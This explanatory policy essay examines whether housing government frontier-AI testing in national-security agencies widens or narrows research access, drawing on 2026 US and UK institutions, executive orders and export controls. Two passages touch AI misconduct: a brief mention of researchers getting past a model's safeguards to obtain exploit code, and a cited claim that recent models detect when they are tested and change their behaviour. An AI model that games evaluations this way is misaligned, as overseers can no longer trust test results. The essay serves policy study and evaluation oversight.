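# Whether national-security housing helps or hurts government access to AI models for safety research

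## National-security framing, mandate and housing, and what research access consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. The American and British institutes work by agreement with the companies, which give them access to models, often before public release, and the institutes report what they find.

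From 2025 both governments recast this work as a matter of national security. In June 2026 the United States went further and placed one part of it, the measurement of models' hacking abilities, under a classified process in which its signals-intelligence agency makes the final decision. Supporters of such arrangements expect security agencies to get better access to the models than a civilian institute could. Critics expect secrecy, a narrower set of questions and a loss of trust among researchers. How much the two sides actually disagree depends on what they mean by "security" and "access", since both words have several meanings.

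Four bodies matter most. The United Kingdom founded its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It was the first government-backed AI safety body in the world, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the one in the title of NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency within the US Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. The EU AI Office,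 part of the European Commission, oversees how developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act and is the only one of the four that regulates AI developers.

### Why evaluators need the developers

Cost explains much of governments' dependence on large AI companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) estimated that OpenAI used 10,000 times as much computing power for GPT-4 as for GPT-2, and that another increase of that size by 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars. He argued that no academic group or start-up could raise that much, so governments have to deal with five to ten very large companies. A rich state could in principle train its own model, and Belfield discusses a joint project between the United States and its allies, but none of the testing institutes has its own frontier model.

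Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and test the model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way in June 2026, so CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai to assess it. Companies that keep their weights private can decide who examines a model and when.

Pre-deployment access is access to a model before its public release. If evaluators find a problem at that stage, the developer can retrain the model, strengthen its filters or delay the launch. If they find it a week after the launch, millions of people may already be using the model. Belfield wrote that, until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model only when its maker announced it or chose to tell them. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's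 *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Public versions are also poorly suited to many of the tests that governments care about. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters that block them. An evaluator who asks the public version to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, may therefore get only a refusal. The resulting score does not show what the model could do for an attacker who had bypassed the safeguards or stolen the weights. Evaluators therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version whose refusals or misuse filters the developer has weakened or removed. According to NIST's announcement, developers "frequently" supply such versions to CAISI. The public version is still useful for studying how well current safeguards prevent misuse, one of the AI Security Institute's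 listed research areas, because that work requires the safeguards to be on.

CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and so is the early-access scheme that the US government ordered in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria for the models it covers are too narrow, or the reviews are too short.

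An institute outside the United States may also need the US government's consent. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing frontier models, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI had resumed testing such models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

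### Framing, mandate and housing

A *security framing* justifies AI safety work as protection against threats to the state, whoever does the work. Narayan used one in his October speech when he discussed Britain's reliance on technology that others develop. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes him as saying, "That is now a question of national security, also a question of democratic power." Such a framing can come with few concrete measures. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the plans in the speech included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

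A *security mandate* is a formal instruction to a body, which may be civilian, to work on national-security risks. UK AISI received one in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, told the UK Parliament that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and the national security community, and leave bias and freedom of speech to other teams. The institute stayed inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, until July 2026, when the government split up the department and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out. The Cabinet Office supports the Prime Minister and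 coordinates the rest of government, but it is not a defence or intelligence body.

*Security housing* is control of the work, or of its results, by a defence, intelligence or national-security body. The clearest example is the American process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities, or scoring them on a common set of tests. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the process classified and has the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency develop it. The NSA's director determines which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The order requires only that NIST, CAISI's parent, be consulted. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray points out to its clients that the final decision lies with an intelligence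 agency and not with a civilian body such as NIST.

People conflate framing, mandate and housing because the same speech often announces all three, but one can change without the others. When Kyle's department announced the British institute's new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he insisted that its work "won't change", which would mean that only the framing was new. The same release announced a new team on criminal misuse, which weakens his claim somewhat. The American case was nearly the reverse. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, took "safety" out of the US institute's name in June 2025, he complained that censorship and regulation had gone on "under the guise of national security". Yet the renamed centre has a security mandate, since NIST describes it as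 leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security.

Some arrangements involve intelligence officials or classified work but are not security housing in the strict sense, because no intelligence agency is in charge. UK AISI's interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. CAISI's agreements with developers allow tests in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. People who work in classified environments accept limits on what they can publish afterwards.

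The distinction affects what one can learn from each episode. Britain's renaming is evidence about a framing and a mandate. It is weak evidence about housing, because UK AISI never left civilian control. The main events in order are these:

- November 2023: the United Kingdom founds the AI Safety Institute.
- August 2024: the US AI Safety Institute announces agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, a date that MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* gives.
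- February 2025: the British institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: the American institute becomes CAISI.
- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- July 2026: the British government moves UK AISI to the Cabinet Office.
- October 2026: the British government confirms that UK AISI is again testing American frontier models.
- November 2026: the British Prime Minister asks UK AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on growing risks from AI, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced.

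### The six parts of research access

Research access covers which models evaluators see, when they see them, how deeply they can examine them, who the evaluators are, which questions they may ask, and what they may publish.

Which models the government can access depends first on which companies have signed agreements. CAISI started with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Access can also depend on a model's capabilities. Under the executive order, early government access applies only to models above the cyber threshold. The timing of access ranges from early in development to long after release. The order envisages access for "up to 30 days" before a developer releases a covered model to other trusted partners, so a developer that offered two days would still fit the wording.

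*How deeply* evaluators can examine a model is harder to put on one scale. The shallowest access is typing questions into the product that everyone else uses. Deeper access can include a model with reduced safeguards, permission to fine-tune the model (train it a little more on examples the evaluators choose), or permission to inspect its internal computations. Belfield expected independent testers to need "structured access", meaning controlled use of a model without possession of it, and perhaps the weights too. Evaluators also want some information that they can't get by questioning a finished model. UK AISI says its collaborations with companies have given it privileged access to their development approaches.

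Research access may extend beyond the institute's own staff to other agencies, foreign institutes, or academics. Any of these can lose access while the others keep it, as UK AISI did during the American block. Classified tests also exclude anyone without a security clearance, however expert.

The three testing programmes differ most visibly in the questions they study. UK AISI's research areas include cyber misuse, alignment (whether AI systems behave as people intend), human influence (whether AI systems could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy) and the resilience of society as a whole. NIST has CAISI focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its examples. The NSA-led benchmark concerns only cyber capabilities. An evaluator with a narrow remit will learn little about alignment, even with deep access to a model.

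The last component of research access is the *right to publish*, which covers results, methods and tools. UK AISI gives away many of its evaluation tools, including Inspect, its software for running tests, and outside researchers can build on them without seeing confidential results. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public transparency about tests and results. Under the executive order, the agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the agencies decide what is appropriate.

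The parts of research access can move in opposite directions, as they did at CAISI in 2026. In May it had agreements with five companies, early access to unreleased models and a regular supply of versions with reduced safeguards. By August members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. In November Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026). The halt must have come after mid-June, since NIST's website carries a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out only then.

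More evidence is needed before blaming security housing for this. The NSA-led process began in the same summer, but CAISI had also lost staff and had no permanent director. Two unnamed former officials also told Burke that a White House office had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Any of these could have silenced a small centre, and White House control differs from control by an intelligence agency.

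### Two meanings of stronger access

The question is whether research access, on each of its six parts, grows or shrinks when a national-security body takes control of a government's frontier-model testing or of its results. The baseline is the same work left in a civilian institute that has a security mandate. The answer depends heavily on this baseline. Defenders of security housing can reply that the civilian institute might not have lasted, in which case the fair comparison is with a much weaker institute or none at all, and nearly any access would be better than that.

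"Stronger access" may mean that government learns more or that safety science as a whole does. The *AI Security Institute* page on the British government's website defines the institute's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks, and by that standard a secret report that reaches the right minister is a success. If evaluators found that a model with reduced safeguards could break into a well-defended network unaided, and classified the result, ministers could act on it and the developer could repair the model. But a university group working on the same weakness in another company's model would learn nothing, and nobody outside could check whether the test was sound. Publishing a full account of the test, though, might help the next attacker.

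The two meanings are partly linked, because governments draw on outside science. UK AISI has more than £15 million in grants for research, much of which it expects external teams to do, and an error in a classified test may go unnoticed for longer than one in a published test. But the two can conflict in the short run. People who agree on who saw which model, and when, may still disagree about whether access improved, because one counts what the government knows and another counts what the field knows.

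## The arguments for and against, and what each predicts

Supporters of security housing claim that it would make safety testing politically durable, increase its budgets, make developers more willing to share their models and give governments the legal power to require it. Critics point to the secrecy, narrower agenda and loss of trust already mentioned. Nearly all of these claims depend on the idea that calling a problem a security threat changes what a government may do about it. International relations scholars have a theory of how this happens, which implies that the gains and the costs have the same cause.

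### Securitisation theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitisation theory its standard form in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. On their account, an issue becomes a security issue when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, usually the state, and an audience accepts this. The audience then tolerates measures it would otherwise reject, and the issue leaves ordinary political debate. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of the Paris attacks of November 2015, after which President Hollande declared that France was at war and ordered a state of emergency that gave the security forces new powers.

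Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, had earlier compared saying "security" to making a promise or a bet, because the speaker does something by saying it. In his view, the speaker claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against the danger. He thought that people in power could always try to use the label to take control of an issue, and that nobody could easily prevent this. The danger may still be real, since a model may well help criminals break into hospital networks, but the theory still applies because it concerns who decides what to do and which rules bind them.

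Applied to the testing of AI models, the theory predicts that officials who persuade a legislature that frontier models threaten the state can ask for exceptional budgets and powers. They can use the same argument to ask for exemption from the usual duties to publish, admit outside reviewers and answer questions in public. A supporter of national-security housing who expects the money and powers without the exemption has to explain why the exemption would not follow.

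*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyses 25 American texts about AI and distinguishes talk of threats from talk of risks. Threat talk names an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies secrecy. Risk talk describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions, which officials can administer through ordinary regulation. If risk talk prevailed, a government could therefore spend more on testing without hiding the results.

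Whether militarization or regulation dominates talk about AI may depend on who is speaking. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67% of the codes that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells assigned, and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. If institutions do shape the talk in this way, moving the tests to an intelligence agency would bring secrecy whatever ministers intended. But "militarization" made up 43.7% of the codes in a report by the Congressional Research Service, which is not a defence body. That report was about AI and national security, so a document's subject may explain the counts as well as its author does.

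Guo and Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps which terms occur close together in official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China. "Safety" was most strongly associated with robustness and reliability in the American texts, with health in the European ones, and with stability in the Chinese ones, where one word covers both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use a shared vocabulary to govern different things. The American texts include Biden's order, so the result may not hold for the administration that signed Executive Order 14409. If Guo and Zhang are right, though, a security framing alone is a poor guide to what a government's testers will do, and one has to look at the institution that employs them.

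### Political durability and budgets

One argument for national-security housing is durability. Politicians who regard AI safety as an obstacle to growth may still fund protection against hackers and chemical weapons, so an institute with a security purpose could survive an election that would have closed a safety institute. The events of February 2025 fit this argument. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, noted that the British institute's name changed after a summit at which the American vice president, JD Vance, had criticised AI safety efforts. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MacKenzie that the name might change so long as the work continued.

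An institute's survival is worth less if its work changes. Carvao (2025) argued in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the American institute's new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. A supporter can answer that a redirected institute keeps its staff, tools and agreements with developers. A later government can redirect it again, whereas rebuilding a closed institute would take years.

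That is a fair answer, but it supports a security mandate more than security housing, because UK AISI and CAISI both survived being renamed while inside civilian departments. To justify a move to an intelligence agency, a supporter must also argue that no civilian department could protect the work through the next change of government. The argument also assumes that AI will inevitably become a security matter. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, denies this and thinks it is a mistake to treat that outcome as inevitable.

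The argument about budgets is similar. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that securitisation concentrates money and attention, and evaluators in the agencies that receive the money can expect some of it. But officials spend the money on the threat as they define it. If the threat is that a rival state will build powerful AI first, the obvious response is to fund a faster AI programme at home. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Deogin (2024) warned in *Against Aschenbrenner* that stories of national rivalry help to create the dangerous world they describe.

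Supporters can reply that a state that buys powerful models will want to know what they do and will therefore fund testing. Task Force Lima is a discouraging American precedent. The Defense Department set it up to create a framework for evaluating large general-purpose models before military use. According to Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, it ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and the department gave few details of how that unit would do its testing.

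### Developers' willingness to share

A developer that hands over an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards weakened, risks having it stolen or leaked. Supporters of security housing argue that intelligence agencies keep secrets better than civilian institutes, so developers will trust them with more. Companies do use the language of security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the advice that OpenAI and Google gave the American government on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI urged a plan that would strengthen national security, and Google described a global competition in AI. However, the paper treats such language as a way to resist regulation, and a company that praises national security in a submission can still refuse to share its models.

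The main objection is that an intelligence agency might want to use the model for spying, or that its findings might lead the government to restrict the product. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a 2019 prediction that developers would increasingly face restrictions such as export controls on national-security grounds. A supporter can reply that the government could do both after a civilian test too, since a civilian institute's reports also reach ministers. The reply is strong, but a developer decides whether to give access based on what it expects to happen, and it may expect an agency that learns of a capability first-hand to act on it sooner.

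Invented numbers help to show how the two fears trade off. Suppose that a developer shares a model only if its benefit from sharing, G, exceeds its expected costs:

G > (leak probability × cost of a leak) + (probability of adverse state action × its cost) + cost of delay

The benefit, G, might include early warning of flaws and goodwill in government. Suppose G is 9, and the losses from a leak, adverse action and delay are 100, 50 and 2, all in arbitrary units.

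| Host (illustrative) | Leak | Adverse action | Delay | Total | Decision when G = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian institute | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.10 × 50 = 5 | 2 | 12 | Refuses |
| Secure host | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.10 × 50 = 5 | 2 | 8 | Shares |
| Secure host, adverse action twice as likely | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.20 × 50 = 10 | 2 | 13 | Refuses |

The developer shares the model with the secure host only if the developer puts the probability of adverse action below 12%, which is just two percentage points above the civilian level. The civilian institute would also get the model if it cut its leak probability below 2%, perhaps through better computer security or by running its tests on the developer's own machines. The gain in this example comes from secure handling, and an intelligence agency is only one way to get that.

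A security agency might also raise G, for instance by telling the developer what foreign hackers are attempting. If G rose from 9 to 14, the developer would share even in the third case. The calculation does not show whether agencies actually offer such benefits.

### Legal compulsion

A developer can refuse the bargain while the arrangement is voluntary. The fourth claimed gain is that legislators who hesitate to regulate AI in the name of safety will regulate it in the name of national security. Ortega (2025) makes an argument of this type in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. He proposes that the law require developers to prepare a "national security case" before they deploy a frontier model and to notify a government agency of incidents afterwards. The agency would then help change the developer's security and safety procedures.

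In the calculation above, a legal penalty for refusing has the same effect as increasing G. A penalty worth more than 3 would lead the developer to share with the civilian institute, whose total was 12. Compulsion could therefore produce access without national-security housing. Ortega compares AI with civilian nuclear power and aviation, both of which civilian agencies regulate in the United States.

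Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells doubt that such duties need a security argument. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and they observe that pharmaceutical and aviation companies routinely accept similar requirements. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* goes further and argues that a security framing works against regulation, because it turns choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival. Legislators who believe that the country must win an AI race will be slow to impose duties on AI developers.

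The best reply is that the more power the government seeks, the more it needs a security argument. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that a scheme under which government registered, monitored and controlled every system above some level of capability would probably require securitisation first. An order to produce a model with reduced safeguards lies somewhere between that scheme and routine reporting. A legal order also requires the developer to supply only what it describes, a limit that a voluntary agreement may not have. An evaluator who wants engineers to explain how they trained the model may therefore get more from a willing company.

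### Secrecy, a narrower agenda and lost trust

The argument about secrecy is that classification keeps outside scientists from checking a result and the public from asking why officials did nothing about it. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that this adds to existing secrecy, because companies conceal how they build their models and military classification conceals how armed forces use them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that requires outsiders to be able to observe what an organisation does, demand its reasons and impose consequences. A legislative committee with clearance might be able to do all of this in private, but university researchers could not.

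Civilian testing is not fully open either, since developers insist on confidentiality and some results would help attackers. But a civilian institute can normally publish whatever its agreements with developers do not forbid, while classified results stay secret until an official releases them. Rost adds that recent models can detect when somebody is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so a published score may mislead readers even if the testers were honest. Publication therefore solves less than its advocates suggest, but this problem is also a reason to want more independent groups running tests.

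Critics also expect the research agenda to narrow. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which means preventing harm in general, from security, which often implies an opponent. Critics who rely on this distinction expect a security body to study what enemies might do with a model and neglect what the model might do through its own faults. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a LessWrong post by a practitioner in the field, raises the same worry about security itself. It warns that attention will go to hostile states stealing model weights and away from weaknesses built into machine learning, such as its dependence on huge amounts of training data.

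Carson answers that safety and security go hand in hand. Ortega's paper partly supports him, because it counts loss of control over autonomous AI systems, a central concern of safety researchers, among the threats to national security. Narrow work can also have wide benefits. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that makes its developers limit what their models can do in biology, which also protects every other country. They add that states gave up their biological weapons programmes out of national interest before they negotiated a treaty.

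These replies refute the claim that a security framing must narrow the research agenda. They are weaker against the claim that housing the work in a security agency narrows it, because an agency tends to study what its mission requires. The NSA's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, while UK AISI, which sits in a civilian department, studies alignment under a security mandate.

The claim about trust concerns academics, who supply testing institutes with methods, recruits and criticism. Some would refuse to work for a body that also spies or fights, and others could not get clearance. With fewer outsiders involved, the tests would get worse, and other scientists would have less reason to trust the results. When UK AISI partnered with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory, AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the industry, warned against superficial scrutiny "under the banner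 of security".

But the same statement called for evaluation that is "insulated from industry partnerships", and voluntary access to models depends on such partnerships. A civilian institute can therefore lose academics' trust by staying close to developers, and an agency with its own budget and legal powers might be more independent of them. Academics would benefit from that independence only if they could see the agency's results. The two professions' views may also be closer than the argument assumes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national-security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of AI leadership.

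### Weaker risk thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West, both of AI Now, also make an argument about the standard a model must meet. A *risk threshold* is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. They trace the idea to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr held that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which ones to accept. Even during the Cold War, American legislators, regulators and experts set thresholds for dangerous technology through public deliberation. The resulting standards can be very strict. At the highest "safety integrity level" that engineers use, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

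Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race with China to escape this tradition. They call the result "safety revisionism". A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the term for a way of setting targets, and that other versions are promises to avoid "catastrophe" with no definition or probability given. They also object that general tests of what a model can do have replaced tests of whether a given system is fit for its job. They expect defence officials to approve unreliable systems, and military standards to spread from there to policing, energy and border control.

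They name UK AISI among the bodies that take this approach. But the institute's page on safety cases, which they cite, dates from August 2024, six months before the institute had a security name or mandate, so security housing did not cause that practice. Their criterion is also an imperfect fit for frontier-model testing. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft for a known purpose, while an evaluator of hacking ability wants to know what any attacker might do with the model, in whatever environment the attacker chooses.

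Khlaaf and Myers West could accept this and still insist that nobody should treat such a test as approval for military use. That warning applies to security housing, because a defence department that tests a model it also wants to use has a motive to set a low standard. But the standards they want to restore include the military's own, and a defence body that enforced its traditional engineering rules would be stricter than any of the civilian institutes.

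### Counting the value of research

The gains and the costs affect different parts of research access, so a verdict needs some way to combine them. A crude measure of the value of a testing programme to outside researchers is the number of models it reaches, multiplied by the share of questions it may ask and the share of its findings that it publishes. With illustrative numbers again:

- Civilian institute: 2 models × 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.6
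- Security host: 5 models × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5

The security host reaches more than twice as many models but scores slightly lower. If it stops publishing, its value to outsiders is 5 × 0.6 × 0 = 0. The government still learns from unpublished work, so its own knowledge is the product of the first two numbers, which is 3 for the security host and 2 for the civilian institute. The government would therefore learn 50% more from the security host than from the civilian institute, even though outsiders would learn nothing from it.

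Small changes reverse the first comparison. The security host would have the higher expected value if it reached a sixth model or published 54% of its findings. It would also have the higher value if it were certain to survive and the civilian institute had a one-in-ten chance of closing before doing any work, which would cut the institute's expected value to 1.44. The dispute over durability therefore matters even to people who care only about published science.

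The measure leaves out how early and how deeply the testers see each model. It also counts every question equally, so it overrates a narrow programme if the 40% of questions the programme drops are the ones outsiders most need answered, possibly including those about alignment.

### Observations that would count against each claim

Spending on AI testing may rise everywhere as models become more capable, and developers may share more for reasons unrelated to where an institute is housed. Useful comparisons are therefore between an institute in a security agency and a civilian one over the same period, or between one institute before and after a change of control.

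| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Political durability | A government hostile to AI safety cuts a programme in a security agency, or leaves a civilian institute's safety work alone |
| Larger budgets | Security spending on AI rises while spending on model testing stays flat |
| Willingness to share | Developers give a civilian institute the same models, as early and with safeguards as far reduced |
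| Legal compulsion | Legislators let a civilian regulator demand models, or refuse that power to a security agency |
| Secrecy | A security agency publishes methods and results as often as the civilian institute did |
| Narrower agenda | A security agency funds work on alignment or other problems that involve no human opponent |
| Lost academic trust | University researchers seek the programme's grants and jobs, and use its results, as often as before |
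| Weaker risk thresholds | A defence body turns down a model because it missed a published threshold |

Outsiders can check the predictions about drawbacks more easily than the prediction about model sharing. Anyone can count publications, but the public learns which models an intelligence agency received, and in what form, only if the agency or the developer discloses it. A lack of public evidence for better access is therefore to be expected whether or not access has improved.

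## Legal powers: what security authority can compel, and how it has been used

Statutes and executive orders are public, so claims about legal compulsion are easier to check than claims about trust. Many laws let a government demand documents from a company or forbid a sale. Evaluators need a rarer power, one to compel access to the model itself, early enough and in a form that allows serious tests. Since 2023, US administrations have used three security powers on AI developers, and none required developers to hand over a model.

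### The Defense Production Act reporting duty

The Defense Production Act is a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden relied on it in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model capable enough to pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

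Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The section did not require developers to let officials run the model. Officials who read the red-team results learned only what the company's own testers had found. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

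The government got access to models through NIST's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which covered major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agreements outlasted the reporting duty, and three more developers signed in 2026, when there was no such duty. This weakens the case that the duty pushed Anthropic and OpenAI to sign.

The Act goes further than Biden's order did. It allows the president to inspect a company's records, premises and property where necessary to administer the Act, and a future administration could argue that a model is property open to inspection. The inspectors would not have to come from an intelligence agency. Biden relied on a defence statute for the reporting requirement but had the Commerce Department, a civilian body, administer it.

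### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to build the NSA-led cyber benchmark and design a framework for developers. The framework would let developers ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

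Developers can decline to take part in the order's review, and the 30-day maximum runs up to the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. Accounts that describe the order as a mandatory review or a 30-day waiting period are therefore wrong. An earlier draft had a 90-day review period, which Trump rejected because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). After the signing, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, said the government would review only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not incremental versions, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

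Developers who volunteer get few firm assurances. The order makes access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property protections, but under section 5 it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The Congressional Research Service also warns that participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results. Honest answers would give evaluators much deeper access than the finished model alone, but the prospect of such questions also gives companies a reason not to volunteer.

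Section 3(c) limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority other laws give federal departments. So the administration could promise not to license models under the order and still require a licence under export law, which it did ten days later.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

By then the administration had used one security power against a developer, in a dispute unrelated to testing. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The company sued. By mid-June, the Brennan Center reported, a federal judge had concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.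 One judge's conclusion does not settle how far the power reaches, and a company can lose contracts while its case is in court.

The designation did not oblige Anthropic to show a model to anyone, but it may have affected access by weakening the company's bargaining position. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. A supporter of security housing could count this as a gain, since the state can compel access without passing a law. But this kind of pressure has no written terms specifying which model the government will see, for how long or for which tests. It also falls on the company that has angered the government, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model.

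The dispute did not end Anthropic's work with government testers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described nearly two years of joint work on pre-deployment testing and said that in the ten weeks before 30 June it had worked closely with the Commerce Department, including CAISI, and with national security agencies. CAISI's place in a civilian department may have helped, because Anthropic could cooperate with one department while suing another. If a developer had a similar dispute now, the NSA's director, who decides whether its model is covered, would work for the department it was fighting. This may matter less than it seems, since Anthropic went on to offer the government more cooperation.

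### The export directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence for any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person worldwide (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

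According to Global Government Forum, which cites Reuters, the administration feared that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the letter. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tried, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but it also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

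The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

Government testing did not trigger the directive. The Brennan Center points out that the letter came before the order's classified testing process could have started. The directive cutting off the model came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, rather than from the NSA or another intelligence agency. CAISI is also part of Commerce, so a developer worried about what the state will do with test results has some reason to worry about a civilian host too. But keeping the model away from CAISI would not have protected Anthropic,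 because the damaging report came from another company.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

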